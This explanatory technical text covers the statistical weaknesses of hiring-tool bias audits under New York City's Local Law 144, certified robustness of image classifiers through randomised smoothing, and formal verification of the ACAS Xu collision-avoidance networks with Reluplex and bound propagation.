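Both bounds assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower bound assumes the tool rejected all of them, and the upper bound assumes it selected all of them. In DCWP's résumé-screening example, the tool selected 170 of 390 black applicants, and 250 people are unknown. The rate for black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%. Dividing by the white applicants' rate of 52% gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with 0.84 in the published table.

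In the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if those applicants all came from one group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### What an auditor can infer from queries

An auditor with access to a tool could test it directly. Suppose she takes 300 real CVs at random, changes only the name on each from a typically white one to a typically black one, and finds that no decision changes. By the rule of 3, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of decisions the swap would change is about 1%. But the result covers only names, and only CVs like those in the pool. The tool might still mark people down for their postcode, or behave differently for another job.

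Measuring a gap between groups takes more queries. With n queries per group and selection rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.39/√n. A margin of five percentage points needs about 770 queries per group, and a margin of one point about 19,000. Reaching the five-point margin for all 14 combinations of sex and race in DCWP's tables would take nearly 11,000 queries in total.

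Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Data that the audited firm selects

Auditors under Local Law 144 mostly work from records that the employer or vendor supplies, as Meta's paid reviewer did. Cen and Alur point out that a firm may leave out some of its records, such as those from a particular period, if it discloses the choice. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 30% for men and 23% for women, and 100 men and 100 women apply each month. In about 15% of months, the women's rate will equal or exceed the men's by chance. There is about an 85% chance of this happening at least once in a year, so a firm that could choose its month would usually find one that shows no disadvantage to women. The auditor's calculation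 would be correct, but a significance test on that month would be worthless, because such a test is valid only if nobody chose the data for their result.

Pooling employers' data can hide a disparity. The rule lets an employer rely on an audit of several employers' combined data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine select 30% of both, and the tenth selects 30% of men and 15% of women. The pooled rates are 30% and 28.5%, an impact ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can publish that figure, although its own ratio is 0.5. Combining data from different jobs can have the same effect. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) describes a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

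An auditor may use test data when there are too few real records, as 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did. In one case, the scores came from a random number generator. An audit of random scores may produce ratios near 1 whether or not the tool is biased.

A firm can also show auditors a model or data that differ from those it uses. Cryptographic commitments to a single model partly address this problem.

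### Employers that published nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and transparency notices from 13. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the study, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were above 0.8.

The study can't establish whether the roughly 95% of employers that published no audit broke the law. Each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law's definition, and has nothing to publish if it decides the tool doesn't. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an employer with no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". This discretion also makes the high ratios hard to interpret. An employer with a poor result has more reason to conclude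 that its tool is out of scope, so the published results may be better than average.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's (DCWP) enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the calls that auditors made to the city's 311 hotline about problems with hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP also found only one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

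Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a more aggressive DCWP with a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. This description covers the department's work in general, so it isn't evidence that DCWP has begun to penalise employers under Local Law 144.

### Disparate impact in federal policy

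While the city's department was expanding, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the legal theory behind the impact ratio. Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The EEOC has stopped investigating on this basis, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

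In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those of 1978, are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that liability for unequal results, regardless of likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which broke the law by throwing out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. Under the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Statistics can still count as evidence of intentional discrimination, so a low impact ratio would remain relevant but carry less weight.

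The DOJ opinion changes the government's position but not the statute. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it, a lawyer said in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines. The agency projected in its agenda a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. The publication noted that the EEOC had not yet issued the rule and that the change would not bind other agencies.

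Neither step alters Local Law 144, because the city's own rule contains the formula for the impact ratio. A third federal change could affect the law more directly. The rule defines its racial and sex categories as those that employers must report on the EEO-1, an annual form on the make-up of large companies' workforces. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the reporting requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). DCWP may therefore have to rewrite the definition.

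## Randomised smoothing and certified image classification

A robustness certificate covers a single input and a vast number of untested altered versions of it. Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to produce such certificates for full-size photographs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved an exact guarantee for the method and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

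### Adversarial examples and the ball around a photograph

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. When a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker can usually make it choose another label with a change too small for people to notice.

A guarantee needs a precise meaning for "slightly". The usual perturbation set is a ball, which contains every image within distance r of the original:

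S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r}.

This distance, written ℓ2, is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one value from 0 to 1, 100 values by 0.1 each, or every value by about 0.0026.

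These changes are small, but *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy left at half that radius. Training a network on adversarial examples often helps, but if the known attacks then fail, that doesn't prove the network is robust. An attack is a search for an adversarial example, and a better search may find one that it missed. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. The rule of 3 doesn't help here, because it applies to inputs drawn at random and an attacker picks the worst one.

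Other researchers prove robustness by analysing the network's own calculations, but in 2019 no such method could handle a network large enough for ImageNet.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. From the original classifier f, it builds a new classifier g:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

To classify an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ added to every colour value. It then returns the label that f produces most often. The guarantee applies to g, while f may be as easy to fool as before.

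The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy typically lies a distance of about 194 from the original (σ times the square root of 150,528). If an attacker changes the photograph by a distance of 0.5, its noisy copies still cover almost the same region, so the vote can't change much.

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image closer to x than

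R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area lies below 1.28. If pA and pB are not known exactly, a lower bound on pA and an upper bound on pB still give a valid radius.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and pA is at least 0.9. The other labels have a total probability of at most 0.1, so pB is at most 0.1, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the runner-up had a probability of only 0.02, with the rest spread over other labels, the radius would be 0.83.

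The theorem assumes nothing about f. It therefore works for networks of any size or design, including ones that nobody understands.

### Why the majority survives

The proof is easiest with two labels, A and B.

1. Fix a change δ of length ‖δ‖. All that is known about f is that it gives label A to at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x. The question is whether it also gives A to more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.
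2. Among all classifiers consistent with that knowledge, find the worst one, which gives A as rarely as possible around x + δ. It must assign A to enough images to make up the share pA around x, so it picks those that are common around x and rare around x + δ. How the two compare depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side nearer x. (This is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.)
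3. For label A to have a share pA around x, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x.
4. Moving the photograph by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With two labels, pB is 1 − pA, so the general formula reduces to the same expression. In the example, the worst classifier's boundary is 0.64 from the input. A change of length 0.4 lowers A's share from 90% to about 68%, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

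The worst-case f is consistent with pA and pB, so nobody can prove a larger radius from those two values alone. A real network is unlikely to be the worst case in every direction, and g may well be robust beyond the certified radius.

### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
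2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA, using the same binomial reasoning as for a run of clean tests. The bound is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck. In the worked example, the candidate would need about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes for the bound to reach 0.9.

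Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 500 photographs would produce at most 0.5 wrong certificates on average. This bound is better justified than the ones for language-model safety tests because the program draws the noise itself, so the noisy copies are independent.

The procedure replaces pB with 1 − pA, which saves effort but means it must abstain whenever the top label has half the votes or fewer. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can still give a radius in such cases. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2, the radius would be 0.18.

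Sampling also caps the certified radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), the value at which a unanimous vote has probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is 3.81. The certified radius therefore can't exceed 3.81σ, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label and so has no limit on its true radius. The cap rises very slowly with n. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, all given the same label, and 5σ about 24 million.

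A system in daily use needs only g's label, which takes fewer samples. With 100 copies per photograph, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds to answer, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, but it abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a change just short of the certified radius, which can't give the wrong label a majority but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains. That could also be harmful in a car that has to decide whether to brake.

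### The first certificates on ImageNet

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
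|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

(The paper's summary attributes the 19% to σ = 0.5, but 3.81 × 0.5 is only 1.9. Carlini and colleagues list it with a clean accuracy of 44%, which belongs to σ = 1.0.)

With 500 photographs, the 49% has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. An earlier version of smoothing by Lecuyer and colleagues, which had a weaker bound, certified only 16% at this radius. The 18-point gap between 67% and 49% consists of photographs that g labelled correctly but the procedure couldn't certify to a radius of 0.5. An attack wouldn't necessarily succeed on them.

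### Denoisers and the results since

A large radius requires f to recognise photographs under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy photographs. Carlini and colleagues did not retrain the classifier, but used a diffusion model to denoise its input. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, so they make good denoisers. Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, it still holds when f is the denoiser followed by the classifier.

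Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best, although the models were also trained on extra data. Denoising each noisy copy in one step worked better than the usual hundreds of steps, probably because every further step adds a little new noise, which destroys information about the photograph. At radius 3.0, however, the method's certified accuracy was only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best classifier trained directly on noisy images.

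Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required or improve the results at larger radii. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do the work of both the denoiser and the classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose the amount of noise separately for each photograph.

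*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does without noise by using a network whose output can't change by more than the input does. If the score that separates two labels is 0.8 away from the point where the decision flips, no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can reverse the decision. The certificate has no probability of error from sampling, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that it takes a single run of the network.

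| | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Clean accuracy | Cost of one certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% | 3 min 52 s |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | up to 77.4% | 1 min 41 s |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | 74.0% | about 1.6 times ordinary smoothing |
| Hu and colleagues | – | 22.4% | – | 41.0% | one run of the network |

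Carlini and colleagues' three clean accuracies are for the same noise levels as the three certified figures. The time for their method comes from a rerun by Lei and colleagues, who used a smaller classifier. Hu and colleagues' network has two billion parameters, but at radius 1.0 it certifies fewer photographs than smoothing did in 2019.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports higher figures, with 65% at radius zero, 62% at 0.5, 58% at 1.0 and 50% at 2.0. Its method adds more noise to some pixels than to others, which makes comparison harder. If the pattern of uneven noise is fixed, the certified region is a stretched ball, and the weakest noise determines how large an ordinary ball fits inside. If the pattern depends on the photograph, Cohen and colleagues' theorem no longer applies directly. Sun and colleagues proved a version for noise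 that varies between photographs, but it requires the noise level to stay constant throughout the certified region.

*DensePure* (2022) denoises every noisy copy several times and takes a majority vote. When Lei and colleagues reran it with their smaller classifier, it certified 38.4% of photographs at radius 1.0 and 18.4% at radius 2.0, and took 52 minutes per photograph. With the same classifier, Carlini and colleagues' method certified 61.0% at radius 0.5, down from 71.1%, and 41.4% at radius 1.0, down from 54.3%. Differences between published figures may reflect the classifier as much as the certification method.

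Computing time matters most for small devices that have to certify decisions on the spot. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 10,000 to 100,000 runs that a certificate normally takes with one run and a calculation. This was up to 494 times faster on such devices. The calculation treats part of the network as linear near the photograph, an assumption that the original theorem doesn't need. Lin and colleagues argue that their certificates remain valid, but the confidence bound they describe covers only random error in sampling from the approximation, not the error of the approximation itself. The linear formula is meant for small changes, and noise that moves a photograph by 100 or more is not obviously small.

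### The loss of clean accuracy

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the photograph. Carlini and colleagues used a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on its own. When they added noise to the images and then denoised them, its accuracy was 82.8% at the weakest noise level and 60.0% at the strongest. The trade-off remains even with a better denoiser. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising step by step, but clean accuracy fell from 68.8% to 47.6% as the noise increased.

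The operator normally has to choose a single noise level for all photographs. In Sun and colleagues' tests, σ = 0.5 certified 64.4% of photographs at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, which is above the sampling cap. With σ = 1.0, 47.8% were certified at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.0. Their alternative uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each photograph and another to classify it. The certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues also had the proofs formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

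On ImageNet, this beat the best earlier noise-adapting method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed σ of 0.5 still did slightly better at those radii, so adaptation mainly helps an operator who also wants some protection at radius 2.0 and can accept a little less at smaller radii.

### Other distances in high dimensions

The ℓ2 ball limits the total change. A rule such as "no colour value changes by more than 2%" limits the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ distance. Smoothing works poorly for rules of this kind. If all 150,528 values change by 0.02, the ℓ2 distance is 0.02 × √150,528 ≈ 7.8, so an ℓ2 certificate that covers the rule must have at least that radius. The radius is capped at 3.81σ, so σ must be at least 2. The noise would then have a standard deviation at least twice the full range of a colour value, and no classifier could recognise anything in the image.

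Using another kind of noise wouldn't solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a limit for the ℓp distances, in which a larger p gives more weight to the largest changes. For p above 2, any noise that protects every possible base classifier must have a variance in almost every pixel that grows at least as fast as d^(1 − 2/p), where d is the number of values in the image. For ℓ∞, this means growth at least in proportion to d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on dimension.

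The prospects are better for ℓ2. The formula for R doesn't contain d, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging four-by-four blocks of pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, so an image four times as wide and as high can tolerate four times the σ. The noise still reduces a real model's performance, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) aims to limit this loss by smoothing in two lower-dimensional spaces.

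The negative results apply to proofs that use only the vote shares and must hold for every classifier. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses how a proof might avoid these limits, and *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes two practical ways to try this. One reduces the dimension of the images first, on the theory that real photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images. The other, double sampling, also records f's votes under a second kind of noise.

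### Classes that overlap

Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable. Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes using one measurement. Class A's measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and class B's between 5 and 11. A classifier that draws the line at 5.5 is right about 92% of the time. No classifier can do better, because the two classes are equally likely between 5 and 6. The lowest possible error rate, here about 8%, is called the Bayes error.

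No point within 0.5 of the line can have a certificate of radius 0.5, so certified accuracy at that radius is at most 83%. At radius 1.0 it is at most 75%. Moving the line doesn't raise either limit. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper bound of this kind for general distributions, and no training or certification method can exceed it.

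This probably does not explain much of the shortfall on ImageNet. Two photographs whose colour values typically differ by 10% of the range are 39 apart, far more than the radii in the tables. Photographs that could reasonably have more than one label are probably a bigger problem, and they also limit clean accuracy.

One way to relax the bound is to require most, rather than all, images in the ball to keep the label. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that overlap reduces the achievable accuracy less under this weaker requirement. But an attacker would look for the exceptions it allows, so it suits random disturbances better than deliberate attacks.

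### Weather, rotation and other real changes

Most changes that occur in real photography move an image far outside these balls. Brightening a photograph by 5% of the range, which many people would hardly notice, moves it by 0.05 × 388 ≈ 19, or 30 times the radius in the worked example. Turning the camera by a few degrees can move it even farther. The photograph's certificate remains valid but doesn't cover either change.

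Smoothing can also cover some image transformations, such as rotation, if the noise is applied to the transformation itself. Fischer and colleagues extended the method in this way in 2020, as *RRISE* (2026) notes. Suppose a program rotates a photograph by random angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and f returns the same label at least 90% of the time. The same proof, with an angle in place of 150,528 colour values, certifies rotations of up to 12.8 degrees in either direction. This assumes that rotating a photograph twice is exactly equivalent to rotating it once by the combined angle. With real pixels that is only approximately true, because each rotation estimates colours between grid points, so a complete proof must also bound that error.

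Unlike rotation, which varies only by angle, fog and rain have no single number that describes how they alter an image. Someone has to model these effects before a classifier can be certified against them, and the certificate would cover only the changes that the model can produce.

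## Verifying the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises whether and how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers built a prototype from neural networks with only five inputs each, all physical quantities such as distance and speed. Engineers can therefore state a safety property as a range for each quantity, whereas nobody can specify fog in a photograph this way. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several such properties for every input in the stated ranges and found that others were false.

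### Forty-five small networks

Work on ACAS Xu had focused on a lookup table that lists the best advice for each situation. The table takes up over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that approximate it need less than 3 MB together. Each takes these inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians counter-clockwise
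- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second.

Two further quantities determine which network to use: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

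Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had gone wrong, the rule of 3 would give an upper bound of two in a million on the failure rate for similar encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so the networks could still fail between the tested points.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict":

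One safety property for the ACAS Xu networks covers an intruder that is almost directly ahead and flying toward the ownship, the aircraft that carries the system. If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" should not have the lowest score. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the property rules out "clear of conflict" in this situation. Here ρ is the distance between the aircraft in feet, θ is the angle to the intruder and ψ is the intruder's heading, both in radians relative to the ownship's heading, and v_own and v_int are the speeds of the ownship and intruder in feet per second.

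Another concerns consistency. If the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft won't lose vertical separation for 100 seconds, the network should either continue with "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". The intruder here is behind and to the right, on roughly the same heading:

If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200, then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

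### How Reluplex decides a property

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of values from the layer before and outputs relu(z) = max(0, z). This function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is the only nonlinear part of the network. Fixing the sign of each z makes the whole network linear, and standard methods can then quickly find out whether any input breaks the property. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex is designed to examine as few of them as possible.

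1. It turns the property into a search for a violation. For the head-on property, it looks for an input within the ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
2. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, looks for values that satisfy all the constraints except the ReLUs.
3. It repairs the ReLUs whose two values don't match. A repair can break other constraints, so it returns to the simplex method and repeats.
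4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 with output z and z ≤ 0 with output 0.
5. In each case it works out tighter limits on the other units, which often settle their signs without further splits.

If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. If the search finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they are a counterexample.

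For example, the network y = relu(x) + relu(−x) cannot output 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. If x ≥ 0, then −x ≤ 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The proof needs two cases instead of four because splitting on one unit settles the other. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

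These are the results for seven of the ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1500 | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | False for 35, holds for 1 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead, flying towards the aircraft: not "clear" | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 hours |
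| Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 hours |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The remaining three properties each concerned one network, and all held. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler problems within 93 seconds, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved only three within four hours.

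The counterexample to the last property in the table was an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also proved robustness around single input points, allowing each input value to change by at most δ. Proof time rose steeply with δ. For one point, the proof took six seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1.

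### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most current verifiers start by computing bounds on the network's outputs. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, takes a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. It is fast, but it ignores that two quantities may depend on the same input.

The function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) is 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term by [0, 1] and therefore bounds f by [−1, 1]. A method that keeps track of the shared term can replace relu(x) with x on this range and get exactly x − x = 0. Splitting the range in half also helps, because interval arithmetic then gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each half. With 100 equal pieces, the error shrinks to 0.01. But a network with five inputs would need ten billion pieces to divide each input's range that finely.

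The leading verifiers keep track of shared terms with linear bounds. Suppose that z lies between l and u. If the range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is what Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call stable. It outputs either z or 0 throughout, so there is nothing to approximate. If l < 0 < u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

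αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example y = relu(x) + relu(−x), the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is 1, so the verifier can prove that y stays below 1.5 without splitting. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2.

When the bounds are too loose to decide whether a property holds, verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each separately. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes a small network that shows why this is useful. The first layer computes a = relu(2x₁ + x₂) and b = relu(−3x₁ + 4x₂), the second computes c = relu(4a − 2b) and d = relu(2a + b), and the output is d − 2c. For x₁ from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3, interval arithmetic gives an output between −56 and 32, while the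 true range is about −33 to 19.

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 25. Interval arithmetic can prove it after two splits on x₁:

| Range of x₁ | Upper limit on the output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 32 | Split |
| −2 to 0 | 24 | Proved |
| 0 to 2 | 26 | Split |
| 0 to 1 | 22 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | 23 | Proved |

Verifiers can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as Reluplex does. This suits image networks better because they have thousands of inputs. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed, and graphics processors can calculate bounds for many parts at once. For problems that are still too hard, Marzari and colleagues offer bounds that hold only with high probability.

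### Soundness, completeness and hard cases

A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since it couldn't prove the limit of 25 without splitting. A program that searches for adversarial examples and declares a network robust when it finds none is complete but not sound. For networks of this kind, a sound bounding method becomes complete if it can split on every ReLU when necessary, though it may take too long to be useful.

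No method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues prove this by encoding a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, as a network. The problem gives a list of clauses, each with three yes-or-no conditions, and asks whether some set of answers meets at least one condition in every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for a condition that is met and 0 otherwise, then

1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when the answers satisfy the clause and 0 when they don't. A network can add these values for all n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in the class called NP. Most computer scientists think that impossible.

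(The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof needs a way to exclude these. The expression in the paper doesn't work, because it also permits 0.5. Requiring x − relu(2x − 1) = 0 does, since between 0 and 1 this is true only at the two ends.)

The result concerns the worst case. Trained networks are often much easier, and Reluplex never had to split on anywhere near all 300 units.

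### What verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compare them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. A seventh edition was due in Lisbon in July 2026, according to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, but its results don't appear to be out yet. For the previous year, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems, 16 of them in the regular track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. Here are its results on six of the sets, where "solved" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample:

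| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety filter for sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| Small images, short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85% |
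| Small images in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems included the property about strong turns, on which Reluplex had run out of time.

The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The networks that generate images are the largest in the table, but only five of their input numbers vary. The sentence filter has few parameters because it is a small classifier that works on the output of a language model, and the proof doesn't cover the language model itself. The competition's largest network had 138 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

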